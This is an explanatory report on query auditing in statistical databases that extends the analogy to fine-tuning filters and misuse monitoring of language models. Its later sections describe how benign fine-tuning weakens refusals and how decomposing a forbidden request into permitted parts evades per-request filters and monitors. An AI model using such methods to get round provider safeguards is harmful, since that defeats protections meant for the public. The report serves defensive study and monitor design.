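Denning also knew of no efficient way to check for overlap, since the system may have to compare each new group with every earlier one.

### Judging one query at a time

In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlörer call a rule "memoryless" if, like the size rule, it decides on each query without a record of earlier ones. They judged the size rule trivial to implement and worth having alongside other protections, but easily subverted when used alone. The overlap rule does use a record of earlier queries, but they dismissed it as of no practical interest because it withholds so much. Six years later, Adam and Wortmann found a consensus that getting round the size rule was "straight forward and cheap".

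A system can block some trackers without remembering earlier queries. Denning and Schlörer discuss a proposal by Friedman and Hoffman to check the sizes of related groups as well. When a user asks about male engineers, the system would also count the female engineers, the men who are not engineers and the women who are not engineers. It would refuse to answer because there is only one female engineer, and this would prevent the subtraction.

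It achieves this by refusing many questions. A question that combines *m* characteristics has 2^*m* related groups, or 1,024 for ten characteristics, and the system must refuse the question if any of those groups is too small. Even then, Denning and Schlörer say, the check usually but not always guarantees security, and only when users are limited to joining characteristics with "and". If users can also use "or" and "not", then whenever one combination of characteristics picks out a single person, the system must withhold every figure that uses those characteristics.

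Another memoryless rule is based only on how finely a table divides the population. It withholds the table if its cells would hold too few people on average. Denning and Schlörer illustrate it with 165 records and four characteristics, from which a user could make 16 tables. Requiring an average of at least ten people per cell would withhold eight of them. The rule reduces the risk of identification but doesn't eliminate it. In data from 27 real databases, tables with an average of about 17 people per cell still had an identification risk of roughly 1%.

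Because trackers were easy to use, Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot give exact statistics on whatever group a user names and also keep individual records completely secret. The owner has to relax one of these requirements, for example by adding noise to the answers. Denning and Schlörer thought that a little noise combined with simple restrictions could give acceptable protection at low cost. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, a review for Britain's official statisticians, report that a snooper can still build a tracker for any subgroup without much effort.

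Suppose a database owner insists on exact answers, and only one engineer in the database is a woman. The total pay of the male engineers reveals her salary to a user who has already seen the total for all engineers, but it is harmless if the user hasn't. A rule that ignores past queries treats the two users alike, so it either refuses both or answers both. To tell them apart, the owner has to keep a record of what each has already learned, which is the idea behind query auditing.

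## Can a database refuse the right queries by checking its whole history?

A system that audits queries checks each new query against all earlier queries and answers before deciding whether to answer it. For example, it refuses to give the male engineers' total to users who already have the total for all engineers, but gives everyone else the exact figure. In principle, honest users are refused only the answers that would reveal somebody's record when combined with earlier ones.

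Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy*, distinguish between searching a finished log for past leaks and auditing online, where the auditor decides on each query as it arrives. Only online auditing prevents leaks. Both methods need a test of whether a set of answers reveals any one person's data, and an exact test exists for sums of ordinary numbers.

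### Rows of zeros and ones

*Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) presents the test as part of a system called Audit Expert. The system stores each answered sum as a row of zeros and ones, with one column for each record in the database. A 1 means the sum includes that record.

Take a database of three salaries, *a*, *b* and *c*, in thousands of dollars:

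| Query | *a* | *b* | *c* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| *b* + *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 130 |
| *a* + *c* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 110 |

A user can multiply the answers by any numbers and add or subtract the results. Applying the same steps to the rows gives the row for the final result. So the answers expose a record exactly when the rows can be combined into a row with a 1 in that record's column and 0s everywhere else.

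The first two rows are safe together. Multiplying the first by *p* and the second by *q*, then adding them, gives *p*, *p* + *q*, *q*. If any two of those entries are zero, the third is too, so no choice of *p* and *q* leaves exactly one nonzero entry. The user learns that *c* earns 10 more than *a*, but not what anyone earns, because salaries of 50, 70 and 60 fit both answers, and so do 40, 80 and 50.

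Answering *a* + *c* as well would reveal all three values. Subtracting the second row from the first and adding the third gives 2, 0, 0, so twice *a* is 120 − 130 + 110 = 100. That makes *a* 50, and the other answers then make *b* 70 and *c* 60. Audit Expert therefore refuses *a* + *c*. If the user had asked for *a* + *c* earlier, it would have refused whichever of the three sums came last.

The auditor avoids trying every combination by keeping the rows in a tidied form, as in solving simultaneous equations by elimination. After the first two queries, the tidied rows are 1, 0, −1 and 0, 1, 1. When a new query arrives, the auditor subtracts multiples of the stored rows from it. If nothing is left, the user could already have worked out the answer, so the auditor gives it. Otherwise, the auditor adds what is left as a new row, tidies again, and looks for a row with a single non-zero entry.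 For *a* + *c*, subtracting the first tidied row leaves 0, 0, 2, which exposes *c*.

This is much more precise than the earlier rules. The overlap rule allowed five totals that together revealed one person's pay. Audit Expert would answer the first four and refuse the fifth. It would also help the hospital researcher, whom the overlap rule stopped after two questions. Totals for women and for men don't reveal any individual's data, and adding a third total for patients over 60 would normally be safe too.

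### The running cost

Tidying also keeps the log short. For a database of *L* records, the tidied log can never have more than *L* − 1 rows, because *L* independent rows would determine every record. The auditor therefore stores at most about *L*² numbers, however many queries users send.

According to Adam and Wortmann, checking a new query takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of records. With 1,000 records, that is up to about a million steps, which is trivial for a modern computer. With a million records, it is up to about a trillion steps for each query, and the table could have nearly a trillion entries. Chin and Ozsoyoglu's method therefore suited small databases.

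Auditing takes less time and storage when users can ask only certain kinds of question, such as range sums. A range sum adds up values for neighbouring records in some fixed order, such as everyone aged 40 to 49. Adam and Wortmann report a later method by Chin and colleagues that audits range sums in time and space proportional to *L*, as long as users have asked fewer than *L* queries. For a million records, this reduces the work from a trillion steps to about a million. Once users have asked *L* queries, the time grows with the number of queries, and the storage limit rises to *L*² again.

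The limit of *L* − 1 rows also limits what users can learn. A hospital with 1,000 patients can answer at most 999 independent sums, and after that only questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. A large database takes a long time to reach that point, which fits the finding in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) that auditing sums on large databases need not cause many refusals.

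### What the sum test leaves out

Audit Expert assumes that users know nothing except the answers. A user whose own value is *b* can work out *a* from the answer to *a* + *b*. The owner can account for this by giving the auditor an extra row, 0, 1, 0, to represent the user's knowledge of *b*, but only if the owner knows that the user has it.

The test also detects only exact disclosure. Adam and Wortmann rated its resistance to users with outside knowledge as very low, because it allows totals for groups of only a few people. If two patients have spent a total of $40 on psychiatric drugs, neither has spent more than $40, but the test does not flag the rows 1, 1, 0.

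When the data can take only a few values, outside limits like that can expose people completely. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four records, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Say that each is 1 if a patient has a certain disease and 0 if not, and that the system has answered three queries:

*w* + *x* + *y* = 1
*y* + *z* = 1
*x* + *z* = 1

The last two equations force *x* and *y* to be equal. If the values could be any numbers, *x* and *y* could both be 3, with *z* at −2 and *w* at −5, and Audit Expert would find no exposed record. But a patient either has the disease or doesn't, so each value must be 0 or 1. If *x* and *y* were both 1, *w* would have to be −1, which is impossible. So *x* and *y* are 0, *w* and *z* are 1, and the user knows all four diagnoses.

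### Why yes-or-no data is hard to audit

An auditor of yes-or-no data must check whether any patient has the same value in every possible database that fits the answers. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that this problem is coNP-complete.

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The question "Do these answers expose anybody?" is in coNP because you can prove a "no" by producing, for each patient, two complete databases that fit all the answers but disagree about that patient. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because it means that for some patient, no such pair exists among a huge number of candidate databases.

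"Complete" means at least as hard as every other question in coNP. A fast method for auditing yes-or-no sums would therefore give fast methods for every question in coNP and NP. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which nobody has solved. The result doesn't establish how slow the best auditor has to be, and it concerns the worst possible histories, so many ordinary ones may be easy to check.

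*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives a short proof. It uses a puzzle with many yes-or-no unknowns, in which certain groups of three must each contain exactly one yes. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete. Each condition has the form *x* + *y* + *z* = 1, which is what a user learns from a sum query. The proof then adds a record *v* that no query mentions. If the puzzle has a solution, *v* could be either yes or no, so it is not exposed. If the puzzle has no solution, no database fits the answers, and *v* counts as exposed only because there are no two fitting databases in which its value differs. An auditor that could quickly tell whether *v* is exposed could therefore quickly decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

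The problem stays hard even when some database is guaranteed to fit the answers, as is always the case when the answers come from a real database. Jonsson and Krokhin also show that sums equal to 1 can express any condition on yes-or-no values, using some extra records. One such condition is "this group of three has exactly one yes, or *v* is yes". Setting *v* to yes satisfies every condition of that kind, so a fitting database always exists. The answers prove a yes for *v* exactly when the original puzzle has no solution.

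The difficulty depends a good deal on what users may ask:

| Permitted queries | Values | Fast exact audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums over any group | Any number | Yes |
| Sums over any group | Yes or no | None known (coNP-complete) |
| Sums over a range of one attribute, such as age | Yes or no | Yes |
| Sums over ranges of two attributes at once | Yes or no | None known (NP-hard) |
| Whether a count is odd or even | Yes or no | Yes |
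| Only maximums, or only minimums | A fixed list of values | Yes |
| Maximums and minimums together | Yes or no | None known (coNP-complete) |
| Medians | Yes or no | None known (coNP-complete) |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the results about ranges, and Jonsson and Krokhin proved those in the last four rows. (NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP.) Odd-or-even answers are easy because elimination works on them as it does on ordinary sums. Maximums alone are easy, as are minimums alone, but a mixture is hard. For yes-or-no data, a maximum of 1 means "at least one of these people is a yes", and a minimum of 0 means "at least one is a no". A history containing both kinds of statement can encode a difficult logic puzzle.

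Stricter privacy can also make the audit harder. An owner may want to refuse even an answer that only narrows someone's value to two possibilities. Jonsson and Krokhin construct a type of query for which it is fast to check that nobody's value has been narrowed to one possibility, but coNP-complete to check that nobody's has been narrowed to two.

Even for ordinary numbers, where each check is fast, the best overall policy is hard to find. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that choosing which queries to answer to release the most harmless information is NP-complete. An online auditor instead handles queries in the order they arrive, so later users get the refusals.

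Kleinberg and colleagues also proposed a faster auditor for yes-or-no data. Shmatikov explains that it looks for pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without, who appear in the same queries. Swapping their diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged, so no user can tell which one is ill. If every patient has such a counterpart, the answers reveal nobody's diagnosis. Some safe histories fail this test, so the auditor refuses some queries it could have answered safely.

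However, this auditor's refusals may also reveal information about patients. If the first query covers only two patients, the auditor answers when exactly one of them is ill and refuses when both or neither are. A user who knows this rule can infer from a refusal that the two have the same diagnosis.

### How a refusal gives away the answer

Maximums show the problem most clearly. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the lengths of three patients' hospital stays, in days. The system has answered that max(*a*, *b*, *c*) = 9. The user now asks for max(*a*, *b*).

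If the true answer is 9, the system can safely give it, because the user learns only that either *a* or *b* stayed nine days, not which one, and that *c* stayed nine days or fewer. If the true answer is 7, giving it would reveal that *c* = 9, because somebody stayed nine days and it was neither *a* nor *b*. So an auditor that looks at the true answer will give it if it is 9 and refuse if it is 7. But the user knows that the system refuses only when *c* holds the maximum, so the refusal also reveals that *c* = 9.

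Shmatikov's slides include two examples by Kobbi Nissim. In one, the system has disclosed that three numbers add up to 15, and it refuses when the user asks for the largest. The only answer that would expose anybody is 5, since three numbers that add up to 15 and have a maximum of 5 must all be 5. The user can therefore infer all three values from the refusal.

In the other example, a refusal and a later answer together reveal the protected information. Three students have exam marks between 0 and 100, and the system tries to stop anyone from placing a mark within a range one point wide. It refuses to add up the first two marks. The user can infer from the refusal that the sum is extreme, so both marks are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The system then reports that the second and third marks add up to 50, which looks harmless. But the second mark can't be 99 or more if it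 is part of a total of 50, so the first two marks must be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

An auditor that checks only its logged answers and not its refusals will miss all of this. A test that works on a finished log, where every query has an answer, can fail when an online system uses it to decide which queries to refuse.

### Auditors whose refusals reveal nothing

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a way to stop refusals from leaking information. A simulatable auditor decides whether to refuse a new query without looking at its true answer, using only that query and the past queries and answers. The user has the same information and could run the same program to predict the decision, so the user learns nothing new about the data from a refusal.

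To protect people under this restriction, the auditor considers every answer consistent with past answers and refuses if any of them would expose a record. For max(*a*, *b*) after a maximum of 9, the answer could be 9 or less. Anything below 9 would expose *c*, so the auditor refuses every time, even when the true answer is 9, and the user learns nothing about who stayed nine days.

The simulatable auditor denies honest users some harmless answers. If each of the three patients is equally likely to have had the longest stay, the leaky auditor refuses max(*a*, *b*) one time in three, while the simulatable auditor always refuses it. When *c* = 9, answering would reveal *c*, and so would refusing if the auditor refused only in that case. Any auditor that protects *c* must therefore also refuse at least sometimes when *a* or *b* has the maximum.

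Suppose that the system has given the highest salary among the five engineers at the firm with ten staff, and a user may next ask for the highest salary in any group of two or more people. A second answer can expose somebody only if one of the two groups contains exactly one person who is not in the other. Of the 1,013 possible groups, 290 meet that condition, and the simulatable auditor refuses them all. The leaky auditor refuses only when that one person earns more than everybody else in both groups. If all salary rankings are equally likely, that happens for about 48 groups on average. The simulatable auditor therefore refuses about six times as many queries, 29% compared with 5%.

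For sums of ordinary numbers, Audit Expert needs no change to make its decisions without looking at the data, because its rows record whose values are in each sum and never the total. The user learns nothing from a refusal of *a* + *c*, because the user could have done the same elimination.

Sums of yes-or-no data are at the other extreme. If a user asks how many people in a group have a disease, the answer could be "all of them", which would expose everyone in the group. Shmatikov notes that with such data, some possible answer always exposes people. A simulatable auditor that refuses whenever exposure is possible would therefore refuse every query, even the first.

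That is absurd for a group of 100 patients and a rare disease, because the patients almost certainly don't all have it. An auditor can be less strict if it refuses only when an answer is likely to reveal too much. Nabar and colleagues built auditors of this kind for maximum and minimum queries in a 2006 paper. With this approach, the owner has to supply a realistic estimate of how the data is distributed and accept a small chance of exposing someone.

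*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes an auditor that computes everything each refusal reveals and adds it to the history, alongside the answers, before deciding whether to answer the next query. In the exam example, the history would already show that the refusal had confined the first two marks to the extremes, so the auditor would detect the danger in releasing the total of 50. The method covers sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics together.

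### Several users, one history

All of these auditors protect against a single user whose questions they have recorded. If one user asks for *a* + *b* and *b* + *c*, and another asks for *a* + *c*, each user's history passes every test, but their combined answers reveal all three salaries. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing could work in practice because they thought it infeasible to account for such collusion between several users, though they considered it too early to rule auditing out.

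The owner could keep one history for all users. For sums, this makes collusion useless, because users can't pool more answers than the auditor has already considered. But all users then share one allowance. The hospital with 1,000 patients can give out at most 999 independent sums, across all researchers, for as long as the data stays secret. In the three-salary database, one person who asks for *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* out of curiosity prevents everyone else from ever getting *a* + *c*. A hostile user could use up the allowance on purpose.

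A shared history also keeps growing, and its entries never expire because a user may keep an old answer for years. Changes to the data make this worse. If *a* gets a raise, the old rows still describe the old salary, so the auditor must keep that column and add another for the new salary. Shieh and Lin (1999) point out that when records change, the audit table and the time needed to process it grow without limit. With a fixed set of records, the table has at most *L* − 1 rows, which limits both.

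Researchers have continued to raise this complaint even as computers have become faster. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* (2009) described existing methods as needing a lot of time and memory, especially when the aim is to stop users from narrowing a value to a small range. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) named the work of tracking past queries and the possibility of collusion as the two main problems with refusing queries.

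An owner can avoid much of this by choosing the answers in advance. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* found that Audit Expert needs far less time and storage in a static mode than when it responds to queries as they come, and that the static mode is practical even for large databases. The owner fixes a list of permitted sums and tests the whole list once. Users can then ask for the sums in any order and pool all the answers without exposing anyone. For three salaries, the list might contain *a* + *b* and *b* + *c*. A researcher who needs *a* + *c* will never get it, even if nobody else has made a query.

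## How far does the comparison between databases and fine-tuning hold?

A fine-tuning provider accepts examples that are each harmless, much as the owner of a statistical database gives out answers that are each harmless. The comparison can be drawn in two ways. In the first, the uploaded examples correspond to the database's answers, and training combines them as a snooper combines totals. In the second, the database is the base model, which is the model before the customer fine-tunes it. The secret is the dangerous knowledge the model absorbed when the provider first trained it, and fine-tuning opens a new way to query that knowledge.

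| | Statistical database | Fine-tuning, with the upload as the pieces | Fine-tuning, with the base model as the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | One person's record | Limits on what the tuned model can and will do | Dangerous knowledge in the base model |
| Who supplies the pieces | The owner, by answering queries | The customer, by uploading examples | The provider, by training the base model |
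| What combines them | The user's arithmetic | Training | The tuned model, when it answers a request |
| What is refused | A query | An upload, or release of the tuned model | An upload, release of the tuned model, or a request to it |
| What counts as a breach | The user can work out a protected value | The tuned model does harm that no single example taught it | The tuned model reveals what the base model would have refused to reveal |

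The database research behind the first column predates fine-tuning services. The other two columns are inferred by analogy, so a method that works for databases may fail for fine-tuning.

The experiment with renamed cities fits the middle column, because the upload contained the distances from which GPT-3.5 inferred each city's identity. The loss of refusals fits the last column better. The everyday instructions that weakened Llama 3.1's refusals contain no part of a forbidden answer, so any dangerous knowledge in the model's replies must have come from the base model. Those instructions worked rather like a general tracker, which gives access to every record in a database. But fine-tuning changes the model, while a query leaves the database as it was, so fine-tuning is closer to letting the customer rewrite part of the program that decides which queries to answer.

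### Unclassified apart, classified together

The aggregation problem in military databases resembles assembled harm more closely. These databases give every item a classification, such as unclassified or secret, and every user a clearance, and users see only what their clearance covers. The problem arises when a collection of items deserves a higher classification than any item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues credit this example to Lunt's *Aggregation and Inference* (1989) in *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center. In the notation used earlier, *H* is zero for each entry and positive for the book.

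The survey separates two forms of the problem. In data association, the link between different facts is sensitive. For example, a list of employees and a list of salaries may both be unclassified, while who earns what is classified. The owner can solve this by moving the link into a separate table with a higher classification. In cardinal aggregation, a large collection of items of the same kind is sensitive, as in the telephone book, and Ashby and colleagues knew of no general solution. If more than 300 of 1,000 entries together would be sensitive, one partial remedy is to divide the entries into ten blocks of 100 and give each user at most three blocks. Users then can't look up entries in other blocks, even ones they need for their work, and they can still pass their blocks to one another.

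Neither remedy seems to work for fine-tuning. Removing a link helps little if training can reconstruct it, as it did with the cities. Capping the number of similar examples would block honest customers, whose files consist of similar examples by design.

T. Y. Lin developed a method for owners who can list the dangerous combinations in advance. The survey illustrates it with four combinations: {*A*, *B*, *C*}, {*A*, *C*, *F*}, {*D*, *F*, *Y*, *Z*} and {*E*, *F*, *G*, *H*}. Restricting *A* and *F* protects all four, because each contains at least one of the two. Restricting *C* and *F* also works, so the owner can keep whichever of *A* and *C* is more useful. To use this method, a fine-tuning provider would have to list dangerous combinations of sentences that customers have not yet written.

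Some experts rejected the idea that harmless items can add up to harm. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argued that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing any number of them does no damage in total. In this view, if a compilation does reveal a secret, at least one of its items was wrongly left unclassified and should be classified.

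Quist's sum is the one a per-example filter computes, and both are flawed because the damage from a set of items need not equal the sum of the damage from each, as when a secret is split into shares. Classifying one key item would protect the secret, but it would also withhold that item from everyone, including people who would never combine it with the others. Ashby and colleagues describe a case where this drawback is too great. An enemy could use a list of every broken circuit in a communications network to find where one more failure would bring the network down, but the people who run the network can't treat each fault as a secret.

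American law has allowed the government to classify compilations of unclassified items. Quist describes a 1982 case, *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, in which a reporter asked for resource ratings of 168 combat units. An Army regulation listed the ratings of a single unit as unclassified, but an appeals court let the Army withhold the set. Quist thought the decision owed more to the court's deference to the Army than to any principle about compilations. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) later explicitly allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the items don't reveal individually. This is almost a definition of assembled harm, but it covers only what a reader could learn from the items, not what a model would do after training on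 them.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison holds best for composition, because the limit on item-by-item checks doesn't depend on an analogy. The proof about half-passwords applies to any rule that scores items separately and adds up the scores, whether the items are queries, telephone numbers or training examples. Whether training combines the examples has to be tested by experiment, and in several experiments it has.

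Outside knowledge is a problem in both fields. Some database researchers made a "closed-world assumption" that users reason only from what the database contains. Ashby and colleagues objected that real adversaries also use specialist knowledge and common sense. Sushil Jajodia went further, writing in *Aggregation and Inference Problems in Multilevel Secure Systems* (*Research Directions in Database Security IV*, Burns, 1993) that it is impossible to determine precisely what a user knows.

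*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) uses a deliberately simple model of lung cancer as an example. Every patient has a 5% risk, smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with the disease adds 15. A researcher who is not allowed to see Carl's diagnosis knows that he smokes, which puts his risk at 30% or more. Both of Carl's parents have joined the researcher's study, so the researcher is allowed to read their records. If both have cancer, the estimate for Carl rises to 60%, even though his diagnosis was never disclosed.

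In fine-tuning, the base model supplies the outside knowledge. The cities experiment worked because GPT-3.5 already contained information about where real cities are. Developers train large models on more text than anyone could read, so a provider should probably assume that fine-tuning can draw on almost any public fact. Unlike Jajodia's database owner, the provider can test the base model to find out some of the information it contains.

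Refusals are informative in both fields too. A database's refusal can reveal a protected record, whereas a customer whose fine-tuning job is rejected learns something about the filter. Participants at the 1991 workshop whose papers Burns edited discussed a closer parallel. Teresa Lunt's summary describes a proposal to keep a database's classification rules hidden while using them to reject wrongly labelled entries. Users could have worked out the rules from which entries the system accepted and rejected, and the rules could themselves be sensitive. Lunt's example is a rule that all flights to Baghdad are top secret.

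A rejected fine-tuning job can reveal just as much. Microsoft's rejection message includes details that customers need to correct a file, but a dishonest customer can use them to learn what data will pass.

Making refusals predictable stops them from leaking information about a database, but it would make a fine-tuning filter easier to evade. A simulatable database auditor can safely be predictable because its rule covers every breach it is meant to prevent, so knowing the rule doesn't help anyone get around it. A fine-tuning filter only approximates the harm it is meant to stop, so a customer who could predict its decisions could look for harmful files that it accepts. A provider therefore has a reason to keep its rule partly secret, which may be why OpenAI's customers complain of unexplained rejections.

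### Where it weakens

A salary is a number in a known column, so a database owner can say exactly what would count as a breach. Partial leaks can be defined exactly too. Guarnieri and colleagues let an owner limit how confident a particular user may become that Carl has cancer. If the limit is 50%, the researcher's 60% confidence is a breach.

Harm from fine-tuning has no definition comparable to the disclosure of a protected value in a database. For example, 200 right-leaning answers about economics contain no protected value, and people will disagree about whether a model that becomes more right-leaning after training on them is harmful.

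The owners of classified databases had similar trouble. The Army treated information about each of its organisations as unclassified and the full list as classified, but Ashby and colleagues report that it was difficult to get anyone to decide how many organisations could safely appear together. Lunt's summary of the workshop mentions army systems that treated any set of more than five records as secret and smaller sets as unclassified. Some participants objected that the Army's real concern was what a reader could infer from the records. Motro, Marks and Jajodia argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994) that owners should be able to name the specific secrets they want to protect.

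A provider could apply that advice to any dangerous fact or skill it can name by testing whether the tuned model has it. The advice is less useful for harms nobody expected. For example, few people would have thought to check whether training on accurate marketing copy for food supplements makes a model less likely to challenge dangerous delusions.

A more serious weakness in the comparison is that training has no algebra. The rules of arithmetic determine what a set of sums reveals, whoever does the calculation. An owner can sometimes judge a partial leak in the same way. In one of Jajodia's examples, the destinations of planes are secret, but the people who fuel them need to know how much fuel each plane takes. That amount narrows down the destination, but the leak is not a serious threat because so many destinations require the same amount.

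Audit Expert could determine whether a set of sums was safe by looking only at which records each sum included. Nobody can judge a fine-tuning file as reliably from its text alone. Syla and Li's sum of small pushes is only an approximation, and what a model learns from the file also depends on the base model and the training method. The hundred examples that did so much damage to Llama 3.1 under full fine-tuning did none under low-rank adaptation.

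### What the provider can do that a database owner can't

A database owner usually answers each query without knowing what the user will ask next, but a fine-tuning provider receives the whole upload before training on any of it. The provider is therefore more like an owner who tests a fixed list of sum queries in advance. It can check the examples in any order, so a customer gains nothing by placing the innocent ones first. But a customer can still spread the examples over several uploads.

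The customer already has every example, so rejecting a file only denies them the provider's help in combining the examples. Quist raised a similar objection to classifying compilations, arguing that an adversary can collect unclassified items and compile them independently. A rejected customer can likewise train an open-weight model on the same file. Rejection therefore achieves most when the provider's model is much more capable than open-weight models.

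The provider's other advantage is that it combines the examples itself, by training the model on its own computers. It can then test the tuned model and withhold it if the replies are bad, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. To run an equivalent check, a database owner would need to see what a user was going to conclude from an answer before sending it.

A provider that hosts the model has its weights, so it can also examine the model's internal activity. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, concluded that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that access to its inputs and outputs alone will not suffice. That conclusion doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internal activity.

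Testing should be easiest when the danger is that fine-tuning will make the model reveal harmful information already in the base model. The provider knows which requests it trained the model to refuse and can try them again. If the model has learned something new from the uploaded data, the provider may not know what to ask.

### Is this a security problem?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that the usual approach to harmful content is wrong in principle. They use "censorship" for any method a provider uses to restrict a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set. Providers commonly treat censorship as a machine-learning problem. They use one model to detect harmful content in another's text, and improve the detector when it misses something. Glukhov and colleagues contend that better detectors will never provide a guarantee, partly for theoretical reasons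 such as undecidability, and partly because a knowledgeable user can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one. Checking each output doesn't reveal what the user will combine it with.

Glukhov and colleagues propose treating censorship as a security problem. Security engineers often deal with threats they can't eliminate, so they limit the damage by controlling who has access to what. In the framework they sketch, every user, model, tool and file has a trust level. An email program, for instance, would carry out instructions only from a source with at least its own level of trust. The system can then contain an untrusted input without judging whether its content is harmful.

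Glukhov and colleagues wrote about requests to a finished model, so applying their proposal to fine-tuning is an inference. A provider that adopted the proposal would consider who the customer is and what the tuned model could do, as well as what the file contains. Ayala's organisation wanted to train a classifier on violent text. If the provider let the tuned model return only a few fixed labels, training it on that text would carry much less risk than training a chatbot on it.

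The best objection comes from limits that Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Their method only works if the user knows how the pieces fit together and which permitted requests will produce them. For example, someone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters must already have the text. So the possibility of assembly doesn't show that the risk is large, and they say the risk needs to be assessed case by case. They also did not study checks that consider several sources of information together, though they expected combined outputs to defeat those as well. An audit of everything in a single upload is such a check, so their argument is weaker against it than against a filter that judges replies from separate conversations. However, training may combine the pieces for a customer who doesn't know how they fit together, which would remove one of the obstacles that Glukhov and colleagues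 describe.

The history of classified databases gives another reason for doubt. Glukhov and colleagues propose a framework adapted from military access-control models of the 1970s, and classified databases used the same kind of control. Jajodia warned that even a database that met every requirement for the highest US security rating would not be safe from inference. Ashby and colleagues explain that the leak comes from the meaning of the data, so it can happen without anyone breaching a security mechanism. Access control can restrict who uses a tuned model and what the model can affect, but it doesn't show whether a particular file adds up to harm. The provider still needs some way, however imperfect, to detect harm in the whole file or in the model trained on it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that machine-learning detectors can make a provider's defences harder to get past.

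## Can monitoring catch harm that is split across requests, uploads or accounts?

Decomposition means splitting a forbidden request into parts that are each permitted. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define it formally in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. A person with a harmful goal *h* sends requests *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ that together achieve *h*, though no single one does. This is assembled harm with requests in place of training examples. A filter that judges one request at a time misses it, just as a filter that judges one training example at a time misses harm spread across a dataset.

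Harm can be split into parts that are each ordinary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a case that OpenAI reported, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a chatbot at each stage, from cover letters to interview answers. Honest applicants ask for the same help, and a request for a cover letter doesn't show that the name on it is false.

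To catch misuse that is split across requests, a provider needs a monitor that takes earlier requests into account. Most of the evidence about such monitors concerns the use of finished models, but a fine-tuning provider has the same problem when harmful material is split across several uploads.

### Two kinds of adversary

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of adversary a provider might want to stop. A security adversary wants the model to produce a single forbidden output. Each request has a set of forbidden replies, and the adversary succeeds if the model's reply is in that set. The model is secure if no such adversary ever succeeds.

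An inferential adversary combines permitted answers to gain forbidden knowledge, as the snoopers who used trackers on statistical databases did. No single reply determines whether the adversary has succeeded, so the measure of success is information leakage, which is how much more the adversary knows afterwards.

Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage with multiple-choice questions. Let *p* be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before using the model, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

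*p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*).

The logarithm measures the relative gain in confidence. Multiplying by *p*′ gives less weight to gains that leave the adversary almost as ignorant as before. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

On biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, decomposition had an average leakage score of 0.95 with one AI model as the adversary and 0.59 with another. Someone whose confidence in the right answer rises from 25% to about 81% would score 0.95. A standard jailbreaking method, which tries to force out a forbidden reply, scored 0.43 and 0.28 with the same two models. The gaps between the methods were smaller on chemistry questions, and one of the two was not statistically significant. Decomposition also triggered the safety filter less often, at most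 0.34 times per attempt on average, so a provider that waits for flagged requests will often see none.

A provider could instead limit the leakage, but this would make the service somewhat less useful to honest users. Monitoring is less restrictive because the provider keeps answering until a pattern appears.

### What a monitor remembers

Brown and colleagues first measured how well a filter recognises the parts of decomposed requests one at a time. Their measure is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. Llama Guard 3, a free filter from Meta, scored 0.60 on these parts. After the researchers trained it on examples of this kind, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.89 on jailbreaks.

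They then had the monitor judge users instead of requests. The simplest version reads a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It works well when half of the requests are harmful but fails when harmful requests are rare, because the monitor is no longer reading the early ones by the time the later ones arrive.

A better version stores each user's 30 most suspicious requests. When a new request arrives, the monitor checks the stored ones together and classifies whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the provider refuses that user's later requests. In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests, this raised Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised that of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still rose considerably when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful.

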